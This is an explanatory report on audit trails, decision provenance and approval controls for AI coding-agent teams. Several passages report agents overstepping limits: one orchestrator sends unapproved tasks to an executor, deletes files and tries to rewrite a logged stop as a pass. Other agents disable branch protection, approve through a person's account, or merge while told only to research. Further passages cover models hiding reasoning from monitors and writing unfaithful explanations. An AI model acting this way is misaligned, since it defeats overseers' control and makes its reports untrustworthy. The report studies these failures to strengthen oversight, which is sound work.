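| Verification | The test did not pass |
| Final status | Finished |

A retry should also identify the attempt it repeats and why the orchestrator allowed it. Otherwise, a later success can hide the original failure.

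The tool's response, such as an exit code, is an observation. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it stops, and any value other than 0 usually means something went wrong. If worker A then writes "the database can't handle 300 requests a minute", that is an interpretation. It may be correct, but the test could also have timed out because another job was using the database. Jarmak advises storing the two as different types of event, because if both are in a general "message" field, readers may mistake the agent's explanation for something the system reported.

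*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a failure by a team of agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart. One step ran a program, which correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The log contained both the program's output and the agent's reading of it, so a reader could locate the error. With only the final answer, a reader would have had as much reason to suspect the program as the agent.

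### From execution history to decision provenance

PROV is a general standard for recording provenance, or where something came from. It links things such as files to the activities that produced them and to the people or programs responsible. PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends PROV to AI agents by putting their prompts, model calls, replies and tool use in the same graph as the rest of a workflow. The new engineer could use such a graph to trace the number 100 back to the model call that proposed it and to the test results in that call's prompt.

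That path might still not explain the choice. Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that a record showing task B followed task A doesn't explain why B ran instead of C. When a model makes the choice, Alnasir would record at least the model's version, its input, the rule or threshold it applied, and the resulting option. Worker A's threshold was that the database must not time out. If that were recorded, a later reader could see that worker A chose 100 without taking the largest client's needs into account.

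Decision provenance also records who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected an action, and on what evidence. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it for three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. A scientist directed a team of Claude Code agents that controlled an X-ray instrument, analysed the results and chose where to measure next. The team kept every message among the agents and the scientist, and the agents' file edits.

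Afterwards, AI models went through the messages in several steps:

1. Two separate passes listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. If only one pass found an item, two of three further checks had to confirm it.
2. The models linked each decision to the ideas and findings it used, and each correction to the mistaken claim. Again, two of three checks had to agree.
3. They looked for later messages that reversed a decision.
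4. They connected decisions to the code edits that carried them out and to the results that followed.

People and models from another company labelled samples of the same material for comparison. In the audit, 59–68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions used another participant's input. A log that named only one participant per decision would have left out much of this.

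The method depends on complete transcripts. Luthra and colleagues cite earlier work in which Kalinin and colleagues tried to reconstruct decisions from microscope event logs and could not fully recover the reasons for them. The shop would have the same trouble with the seven-line trace above.

### Where a failure begins

A taxonomy, or list of failure types, gives investigators common terms. The best-known one for teams of agents is MAST, from Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It has three groups, and the orders case has an example of each:

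| Group | Example in the orders case |
|---|---|
| System design | The orchestrator gives B and C overlapping instructions |
| Alignment between agents | B and C never find out about each other's work |
| Checking of the task | The reviewer confirms that the tests pass but ignores the number |

A newer taxonomy from Raj and colleagues sorts 41 types of failure by the interaction where the fault began and the component that needs repair. The best of four AI judges scored 0.76 for agreement with people's labels, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Jarmak notes that this shows the labels are reproducible but doesn't show that they identify the true cause.

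To find the cause, Jarmak looks for the first upstream failure, the earliest error that materially reduced the run's chance of success. A step is a plausible cause if doing it correctly, with everything before it unchanged, would have prevented the same failure from happening in the same way. Suppose a planner picks an outdated interface, a worker implements it faithfully, and a verifier reports that the parts don't fit together. The planner is the first suspect, because the worker passed the error on and the verifier detected it. If the planner's documentation was out of date, the fault may lie in the documentation rather than with any agent.

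The refused orders are harder to assign to one agent. If worker A had tested 200 and found it safe, the client might never have hit the cap, so worker A is a candidate. So is the reviewer, if its instructions included checking the number. Jarmak argues that investigators should judge agents by the duties they had during the run, not duties inferred in hindsight. A trace can't settle the question unless it includes the reviewer's instructions.

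### How well models identify the agent and the step

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers have tested whether AI models can do it. The usual benchmark is Who&When, from 2025, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. At first, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

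Scores have risen a lot since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter called DuoTrace, built by training a small model on successful runs. The filter scores how unusual each step in a failed run is, then keeps the most unusual 20% and the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. A language model then reads only this shorter trace. With DuoTrace, an existing method called CORRECT rose from 62.5% to 72.3% at identifying the agent that caused the failure, and from 41.9% to 50.0% at identifying the step.

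BLADE examines handoffs instead. It first estimates which earlier messages each step relied on, then checks whether the step used them faithfully, which the agent in the presidents example failed to do. Across four sets of failures, the first stage alone changed accuracy in identifying the step at fault by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points. Checking how the agents used the messages added another 2.4 to 3.4 points in every set. A parent identifier in a trace provides even less information than the first stage, since it shows which agent started another, not which messages the new agent relied on.

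The table gives some of the results. *ASCon* (2026) is a model trained specifically to trace failures, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the TraceElephant benchmark.

| Method | Failures | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best early methods | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | Who&When | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | Natural failures of the agent team Magentic-One | 58.6% | 31.0% |
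| BLADE | Errors inserted into Magentic-One's runs | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| ASCon | Mixed tasks, including code | 81.6% | 63.9% |
| Best method on TraceElephant | Natural failures, including code | 66.7% | 33.3% |

As its two rows show, BLADE found 81% of the inserted errors but 31% of the natural ones. The inserted errors come from Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers who built the set inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. The labels are reliable because the researchers know exactly what they changed.

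Inserting an error can also make it easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple program that looked at the words of each step in isolation. It found 95–100% of the inserted errors in two of the benchmark's systems. In one of these, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped after the error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a model would do well on the shop's own failures.

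People don't always agree on which step caused a failure, either. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labeled each of 486 failures. Their agreement on the decisive step, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 on the customer-service tasks and 0.67 on the 86 coding tasks, which averaged 120 steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites several studies that cast doubt on whether a failure has a single decisive step.

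These results are good enough to give an investigator a list of steps to read first, but a person still has to assign blame because even the best-scoring method on Who&When misses the decisive step half the time.

### Whether fuller traces make diagnosis easier

Who&When includes what the agents wrote but not the full prompts they received. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure from the agents' output alone. They built TraceElephant to include each agent's inputs, tool calls and configuration, as well as the design of the system. Of the 220 failures in TraceElephant, 44 come from SWE-Agent, a coding agent.

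They then removed parts of the traces and asked a model to diagnose the same failures:

| Information in the trace | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Without the inputs, the model found the decisive step about a third less often. OpenTelemetry leaves out most of those inputs by default. A team that adopts the conventions without turning on prompt recording would save storage and protect some personal data, but its traces would be much less useful for finding the cause of a failure.

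Rerunning the system from a suspected step, with a correction, raised the score for steps from 30.3% to 33.3%. In all of these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the best score for steps was 27.6%. The shop's situation is closer to the tests without the answer, because nobody there knows what the right cap would have been.

There is less evidence from human developers. Jarmak describes a study by Nadeem and Malik (2022), who moved a program with 22 known bugs to a workflow engine and reported that the bugs became easier to locate. But only one person took part, the comparison times came from a different study, and the program didn't use AI agents. Jarmak also mentions an organisation where people reviewing failures argued from opinion until it began recording decisions, inputs, retries and outcomes. Both accounts fit the results from TraceElephant,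 but neither measures how much time a full trace would save a developer.

### What to keep for a question asked months later

The shop needs its own copy of a session because the model provider's copy can expire as quickly as Claude Code's local transcripts, long before the new engineer arrives. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps data sent to its models through the API for 30 days by default, and keeps none for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

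It doesn't have to keep every span. The shop could set the period according to what each part is for:

| Part | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Decision record | As long as the code exists |
| Inputs, tool requests and raw results behind a recorded decision | Until a new decision replaces it, and then for as long as someone might dispute the old one |
| Instructions to the agents that reviewed it | The same |
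| Everything else in the trace | A few weeks, for debugging |

For the cap, the second row would cover both load tests with their settings and output, the ticket, and the versions of the limiter, the database and the model. These would take far less space than the whole transcript. The team has to choose them when it writes the decision record, before anything expires, and exempt them from sampling.

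Jarmak points out that a link to the "current repository state" is useless later, because the repository will have changed. The trace should identify the exact commit, or contain a hash of the file and a link to a stored copy. It should also state its format version and distinguish data the team removed on purpose from data nobody recorded. Otherwise, an empty field for the reviewer's instructions could mean that there were none, that someone deleted them or that the program never saved them.

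The selection may still leave out something an investigator needs, such as a sign that another job was using the database during the load test. If the evidence can't separate two causes, Jarmak recommends recording the verdict as unresolved and naming the observation that would have settled it. For the refused orders, the missing observation might be whether anyone had told the reviewer to check the cap. The shop could then start saving reviewers' instructions.

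## Can a record written by agents be believed?

Suppose the new engineer finds this note from worker A: "The load test at 300 requests a minute timed out, so I set the cap to 100." Before relying on it, the engineer needs to know three things:

- whether the note still has its original wording;
- whether the load test took place and timed out;
- whether the timeout was the real reason for choosing 100.

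These questions can have different answers. Worker A could have run the test and reported it accurately, but chosen 100 because the code next to the limiter already used that number. A later edit to the note could also have replaced a true statement with a false one.

### When agents record their own checks

Agents have sometimes given false accounts of their own actions, so a note about a test doesn't prove that the test was run. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) examines a related problem, in which the same agent checks a team's work and records the results.

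In their workflow, Claude Code turns a decision record into a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and a person approves each document before the next stage. An orchestrator then gives each task to a separate agent, the executor, with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator has to do the following:

1. List the path, size and modification time of every file in the project folder.
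2. Compare this list with the one from the start of the current round of work.
3. Check that the tasks completed so far had declared every file that changed.
4. Write the result in a log, and stop the round if there is an undeclared change.

These steps are instructions to the orchestrator. No separate program carries them out or forces it to stop.

Abdo and Brom studied nine features in seven projects from September and October 2026. Four of the features were software, and the other five were books or research documents. The orchestrator recorded 247 checks and flagged undeclared changes in 11 of them, but the check stopped the work in only four of those 11.

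| Source of the undeclared change | Cases | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A program that synchronised files with the cloud | 6 | The check stopped three rounds. Two others stopped because a different test had failed. In the last, the orchestrator deleted the files without asking, and the round then paused |
| The orchestrator, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | Work continued each time, once after the orchestrator had logged a stop |
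| A command that verified a task | 1 | Work continued |
| A syntax check that the executor ran on its own initiative | 1 | The check stopped the round |

The case in which work continued after a logged stop came from a project to revise a technical book. The orchestrator had asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to a list that the authors had already approved. A reviewer agent reported that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the orchestrator edited them and sent them to the executor within two minutes. The authors later objected and ordered the orchestrator to restore the original figures.

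The next check flagged this reversal as an undeclared change, and the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to rewrite the result as a pass, but the script targeted the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log. Four minutes later, the orchestrator moved on to checking the next block of tasks without having heard from the authors.

Abdo and Brom had ordered the reversal, so the orchestrator may have treated the stop as a mistake to correct. Even so, if the script had worked, anyone reading the log would have seen an ordinary pass. Abdo and Brom could reconstruct the attempt because they also had the session's transcript. The main transcripts survive for only three of the seven projects, so a successful rewrite in one of the other four might have gone unnoticed.

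The 11 flagged checks also understate the number of undeclared changes. When Abdo and Brom read all 247 entries, they found more in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. In one project, for example, the orchestrator had rerun parts of a video-analysis program outside any task. At least three times, it made a new list of files to compare against that already included changes made outside the tasks. Abdo and Brom give examples but no total, because it is debatable whether a change they had authorised counts as undeclared.

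The reviewer's reports weren't fully independent either. The orchestrator was supposed to give the reviewer only the document's location and stage, but in 39 of the 81 recorded requests it added other text, including claims that it had fixed earlier problems. At the shop, a recorded approval of the limiter could partly reflect what the orchestrator had told the reviewer.

Yet the same logs worked well for resuming interrupted work. The book project ran in eight rounds over 15 days, and a video-analysis feature ran in nine rounds over six days. In three projects, a session filled its context window partway through the work. Each time, the agents used an automatic summary, the ticked tasks and the log to carry on. In one project, though, a round stayed marked as in progress after it had ended.

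If an agent marks a task done when it isn't, the error tends to show up soon, because the next agent looks for the finished work and doesn't find it. But a check wrongly recorded as passed may cause no visible problem for months. Successful handoffs are therefore weak evidence that the same log would satisfy an investigator.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the checks prevented any undeclared changes. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. Claude Code analyzed logs that it had written itself, and no second person checked how it classified the cases. The orchestrator didn't save a list of files for every check, so nobody can repeat the individual comparisons. But these limits matter less for the attempted rewrite, which Abdo and Brom read in full in both the log and the transcript.

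### Whether the written reasoning led to the choice

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. A transcript that includes this reasoning may not show why the model made a choice, because a model can write a convincing explanation that played little part in its decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step has to make a difference to the answer, and the conclusion has to depend on the reasoning. One test is to replace a statement with its opposite. Suppose worker A's reasoning includes "the database timed out at 300". If this is changed to "the database coped with 300" and the model still chooses a cap of 100, the timeout didn't determine the cap.

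Researchers often test the faithfulness of a model's explanations by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. If the model changes its answer to B, the hint affected it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. Those models are now old, and planting hints is an artificial test.

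Models also give unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues that looked for contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The paper's own experiments also found actions that a reader couldn't have predicted from the reasoning, even though the reasoning gave no false cause. For example, Worker A might correctly write that the cap must protect the database without explaining why it chose 100 over 150.

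However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task, and another in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A long crash diagnosis in which each step depends on the last is therefore probably more trustworthy than a two-sentence justification for choosing a round number.

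Readers can't reliably tell the difference from the text alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside models for concepts that supported both the written reasoning and the model's direct answer. They then removed these shared concepts and measured the effect:

drop = probability of the answer before removal − probability of the answer after removal

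A large drop means the model was using those concepts to reach its answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that only causal tests of this kind can establish faithfulness. The shop couldn't run this test on a commercial model because the test requires access to the model's internal calculations.

If the shop had kept worker A's inputs and could still use the same model, the new engineer could run a rougher test from the outside by repeating the task several times with a load test that passes at 300. If the model still usually chose 100, the timeout was probably not the main reason. This would show how the model tends to behave, which is weaker evidence about what happened in worker A's original run.

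### Reasoning that models don't write down

A transcript can also lack the reasoning because the model never wrote it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people follow what AI systems are doing are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected.

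One of AISI's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the earlier models AISI had tested. Choosing a rate limit after two load tests is much easier than a 40-minute maths problem, so a model like this could plausibly make the choice without writing anything about it.

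AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, so the result doesn't show that coding agents routinely hide their reasons.

The change has been quick. In March 2026, OpenAI considered it reassuring that models had little control over their visible reasoning, as the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* suggests. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had linked two trends to the way companies build models:

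- Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes to their internal design have the same effect.
- Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models produced, can give models more control over what they write.

OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) concludes that better text prediction will also make this monitoring harder. Transcripts from future agents may therefore explain less than today's, even if a team saves every word.

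### What model providers show

Providers also hide or shorten some of the reasoning that models do write. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the providers' documentation in May 2026:

| Provider | What customers could see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, depending on the setting. The default for its Fable and Mythos models was nothing |
| OpenAI | A summary, and a count of how much text the model had used for reasoning |
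| Google | The model's reasoning next to its reply, in the Agent Studio console |

These differences may partly explain why only about a third of the SWE-chat sessions contained reasoning. A provider's summary may also obscure a decision, as the log summaries at Idaho National Laboratory did.

The shop should therefore check what its provider returns before it counts on transcripts for reasons.

### How to show that nobody changed an entry

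A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry gets a short code calculated from its own text and the previous entry's code. A toy version could use only the number in each entry:

new code = remainder when (7 × previous code + number in the entry) is divided by 97

The first entry uses 0 as the previous code. The last column shows the codes after someone changes 300 to 200:

| Entry | Original number | Original code | Code after the change |
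|---|---|---|---|
| The load test failed at this cap | 300 | 9 | 6 |
| The load test passed at this cap | 100 | 66 | 45 |
| The worker chose this cap | 100 | 77 | 27 |

Changing the first entry alters every later code. But the toy formula is easy to cheat, since changing 300 to 203 would leave all three codes the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make such a substitute impractical to find.

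Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate the codes after it. They can also delete the last few entries, and the shorter chain will look valid. To catch either change, the shop has to keep a copy of the latest code, here 77, somewhere that person can't reach.

A digital signature can protect that code. A program signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder signed exactly that value. The protection depends on who holds the secret key. If agents sign their own entries, as grite allows, an agent could rewrite an entry and sign it as easily as the original. In the book project, the orchestrator's script could have changed the log and signed the new version.

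Write-once storage prevents changes instead of exposing them. It allows new files but blocks any change or deletion of stored files until a set date. The shop would have to remove customers' personal data from a transcript before storing it there, because the shop might not be able to erase the data later.

| Problem | Hash chain, with the latest code kept elsewhere | Signature, with a key the agent can't use | Write-once storage |
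|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes 300 to 200 in a stored entry | Exposes it | Exposes it | Prevents it |
| Someone deletes the whole log | The remaining code shows that a log existed | Does not prevent it | Prevents it until the set date |
| Worker A gives a false reason from the start | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |
| Nobody records worker C's session | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |

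### A signed statement about a commit

An attestation is a signed statement about how something was produced, tied to it by a hash. JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing programs, has proposed one for agents' work. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe the design but don't report it in operation. It would work like this:

1. Software attached to the agent's program records the prompts, visible reasoning, replies, tool calls and results. It can read the agent's own transcript, or intercept its requests to models and tools.
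2. When someone commits the code, the software uploads the session logs to a registry, a store outside the agent's reach.
3. It creates a statement that identifies the commit and gives the address and hash of each log, then signs it.
4. Before a merge or release, another program checks the signature, confirms that the statement refers to the right commit, and compares every log with its hash. It blocks the change if anything is missing or doesn't match.

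A shortened statement for the rate limiter might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "uri": "<address of the commit>",
    "digest": {"gitCommit": "<commit identifier>"}
  }],
  "predicate": {
    "processType": "code-development",
    "sessionsLogs": [{
      "uri": "<address of worker A's log>",
      "digest": {"sha256": "<hash of the log>"}
    }],
    "result": "COMPLETED",
    "owner": "<the engineer who owns the orders service>"
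  }
}
```

The full version also identifies the agent's program and gives the start and end times. It can list the model, tools, guidelines and ticket. Kainan and Hershman recommend making the statement for the commit that reaches the main version, since developers often rewrite earlier commits. This would avoid some of the broken links that squash merges cause.

According to Kainan and Hershman, the signature shows that an approved signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true or complete. It also can't prevent deletion. If worker C's session never passed through the recording software, the statement could omit that session and still have a valid signature.

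A valid statement can also leave out the decision itself. One of Kainan and Hershman's examples concerns a rate limit on an orders service. The statement lists the owner, reviewer, ticket, model and guidelines, but not the size of the limit or the reason for it. A reader would have to search the session logs for both.

Kainan and Hershman see an advantage in keeping the statement when someone has to delete a log, for example because it contains personal data, since the statement would still show who owned the change and which tools the agents used. But nobody can recover a deleted load test from its hash. Removing even one customer's name from a log would also change its hash, so later checks would fail unless the shop signed a new statement.

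The design includes a second kind of statement, in which a model reads the session logs and judges whether the agents followed the company's policies. Signing a verdict such as "ALIGNED" protects its wording but doesn't make the model's judgement more accurate.

### A common format for signed conversations

JFrog's design lets each log keep its agent's own field names. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) instead proposes a common format for the logs. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The February version expired on 23 August 2026.

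The draft has four goals:

- to assure readers that a recording matches the conversation that took place;
- to provide a structure that suits most agents and can grow;
- to give evidence of how the recording was made;
- to let auditors check the recording later, and prevent its signer from denying it.

A signature helps most with the last of these. It can't achieve the first by itself, because a faulty recorder could leave out a message before signing the record. Readers also need evidence that the recorder worked properly.

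Birkholz and Heldt's format, based on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents, divides a session into messages, tool calls and results, reasoning, and system events. A record may contain the reasoning as plain text or encrypted text, or omit it, so a record can be valid even if the shop can't read any of the agent's reasons. Signing is also optional.

Some details in a signed record may not come from the agent. Cursor's logs lacked timestamps, session identifiers and the name of the model, so the program that converted them created an identifier and entered "unknown" for the model. This is harmless if readers know about it, but the signature would cover the invented identifier just as it would a genuine one. Birkholz and Heldt also include a section for linking lines of code to conversations, which they had not yet tested on real data.

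### What the surrounding software should record

Abdo and Brom suggest that the program around the agent should run the checks, save the results and enforce the stops. They haven't tested this, but they cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues that supports the last part. In that study, agents ran past limits that appeared only in their prompts, and one reached 67 rounds when its limit was 30. A limit enforced by the program doesn't depend on the agents following their prompts.

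A strict check would also stop the work for trivial reasons. More than half of the 11 flagged changes came from the cloud program. Comparing the files' contents would prevent false alarms when only a modification time has changed, but the check would still flag new temporary files. Abdo and Brom suggest listing such outside programs in advance. They also suggest giving people a formal way to request changes during a round, so that the check can account for them.

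At the shop, the work of recording could divide as follows:

| Fact | Who or what should record it |
|---|---|
| The time, the session and the model's version | The program that runs the agent |
| The load test's settings and raw result | The program that runs the test |
| The files that changed | Git, or a program that compares hashes |
| Whether a check passed, and whether work stopped | The program that runs the check |
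| Whether the engineer approved the cap | A system where agents can't act under the engineer's account |
| The options worker A rejected, its reasons and its doubts | Worker A, with links to the test results |

The programs should store these facts where the agents can't edit them. Many coding agents run with the developer's own permissions, so an agent may be able to change a transcript stored on the same machine. Sending each entry to a separate server as soon as it is recorded would leave the agent little chance to change it.

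The agent has to fill in the last row itself, because no other program can report which options it considered. The record should label that row as worker A's account. The new engineer could then rely on the stored result for the timeout at 300, and treat "so I set the cap to 100" as an explanation that might be incomplete.

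## Can the record show an auditor who decided?

Many companies require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect. This rule, called separation of duties, makes it harder for one person to introduce a mistake or a deliberate flaw that nobody else has seen. Auditors usually check it by looking at accounts. If one account opened the pull request and another approved it, they take this as evidence that two people agreed to the change.

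Agents can make that evidence misleading. Suppose worker A opened the rate-limit pull request through a colleague's account, and the reviewer agent approved it through the engineer's account. GitHub would show a change by one person and an approval by another, even if neither had looked at the number 100.

### Approvals at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?*, by Adam Manji, measures how often this happened at Bashi AI, the London start-up where he is technical lead. Bashi's software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. Prospective clients wanted to know how Bashi protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant reports on a company's controls over data. Bashi planned to offer its approval rule as evidence. Under that rule, a change could enter the main version only after the required test had passed and an account other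 than the one that wrote the change had approved it.

The engineering team was Manji and two engineers, all of whom used agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. No agent had its own GitHub account. An orchestrator merged finished work, and another agent reviewed the engineers' pull requests and approved them through Manji's account.

The team merged 786 pull requests in the twelve weeks from 21 July to 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 had an explicit marker, such as a commit trailer naming the agent, and the other 428 came from Manji's account, which agents nearly always used when opening pull requests.

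GitHub enforced the approval rule without interruption from 3 October. In this period, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main version, not counting those from a bot that updates software libraries, and all 263 satisfied the rule.

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
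| Manji's only | An engineer's | 71 |

For each of the 71 merges in the last row (27% of the total), an agent had submitted the only valid approval. In 57 of them, the change also had an agent's marker. For those 57, GitHub's record showed one person checking another's work, although agents had helped write the change and had submitted the approval. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product. Manji had designed the process this way, so the agents weren't evading the rule.

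### A check of every merge

Manji didn't assume that GitHub had enforced the rule correctly, and recomputed the result for every merge from GitHub's stored records. A merge passed if it met two conditions:

- **Approval:** before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the final commit. This was the reviewer's latest verdict, and nobody had dismissed it.
- **Test:** the latest run of the required test on that same commit had started, finished and succeeded before the merge.

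Both conditions refer to the exact commit because code can change after a review. If a reviewer approved a cap of 100 and worker A then pushed a commit raising it to 500, the approval would not count because it applied to the earlier commit. A test that passed ten minutes after the merge would not count either.

| Period and destination | Merges | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, when administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 |
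| 28 September to 2 October, when the rule applied with exceptions | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, into the main version | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

GitHub's enforcement should produce the perfect result in the third row. The check was more useful for finding merges that the enforcement had missed.

Some of these merges happened because agents had switched the approval rule off. Manji's account had administrator rights, so any agent using it could change the settings that protected the main version. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Starting the next day, agents suspended the rule before individual merges and restored it afterwards, during a security repair that the team had logged as an emergency. Agents made every change to these settings that appears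 in the transcripts.

A program also recorded false results. On 1 October, the merge script logged four pull requests as passing the required test because it had read a combined status instead of that test's result. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. A program's record of a check is therefore safer to rely on than an agent's own report only if the program reads the right result.

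The six failures in the last row came from a single command on 14 October, when the orchestrator merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. The pull requests were stacked, each building on the branch of the one below it, so each merge changed the code in the next. As a result, six of the seven approvals no longer matched the merged code. The tests on those six started about 8 to 11 minutes later, and all of them passed. Bashi's rule didn't cover these working branches, and an engineer approved the combined change again before it reached the main version. But GitHub's history attributes all seven merges to the technical lead.

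### What GitHub and the transcripts couldn't establish

Manji searched the saved transcripts for approval and merge commands and matched them to GitHub's events to find out whether a person or an agent had submitted each approval. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. After 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval.

Neither source showed who had made the decision. Manji had sometimes decided and told an agent to submit the approval, and had sometimes left the decision to the agent, but kept no note of which. Someone at Bashi may therefore have made decisions about the 71 merges, but nobody can now find out who decided.

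The other 192 merges don't necessarily show that a person reviewed the changes unaided either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer reported that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings against real data, read the final text and decided whether to post it. A person probably did decide on these approvals, but didn't necessarily read every line.

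GitHub can also treat a conditional approval as unconditional. The same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as approvals, and Manji's account merged both without the fix. At the shop, "Approved, provided the owner confirms the cap" would have the same effect as an unconditional approval. Manji advises reviewers to put such conditions in a request for changes, which doesn't count as approval.

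The study covers one company, one repository and three people, with only two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The 27% figure is therefore weak evidence about other companies. The gap in GitHub's record is more certain, because GitHub stores the same fields whether a person or an agent submits the approval.

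### Approvals that agents can't give

Written instructions alone didn't hold Bashi's agents back. In August, a worker told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of 45 standing corrections that Manji later counted, 35 existed only as text for agents to read, and software fully enforced only three. Manji therefore recommends controls that don't depend on an agent's obedience:

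1. Give each agent role its own account, so that its actions no longer appear under a person's name.
2. Count only approvals from people. On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also review them, so separate accounts are not enough. The team can list only people as code owners, who are responsible for particular files, and require approval from one of them.
3. Let only people change the protection settings.
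4. Require approval of the latest changes by someone other than whoever pushed them.
5. Record which session submitted each approval or merge, and whose decision it was carrying out.

If an agent can write the decision record, the record is not independent evidence that a person consented. The approval needs to come through a channel the agent can't use, such as an account whose credentials no agent holds. At the shop, the engineer could approve pull requests from a phone and keep that account's keys off the machine where the agents run.

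The request could include a specific question, such as "Do you accept 100 requests a minute until the larger database is running?", so that the engineer's answer shows they considered the cap. Manji similarly suggests that a team state what an approval means. At Bashi, it might mean that a person validated the agents' findings and accepted the change, without necessarily reading every line.

Bashi had only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist in place during the study, a merge script that reads the required test instead of a combined status. Manji had also run the check of every merge, but only once. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using Manji's account, though Bashi planned to give them their own identities before the audit.

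Manji cites another project that moved its agent to a separate GitHub identity in October 2026 after finding the same problem. When GitHub's coding agent writes a change, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who requested it. But since September 2026, GitHub has let its Copilot reviewer submit approvals that count toward the required number. A team that needs a person's decision would have to exclude those approvals.

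### Standards that call for independent review

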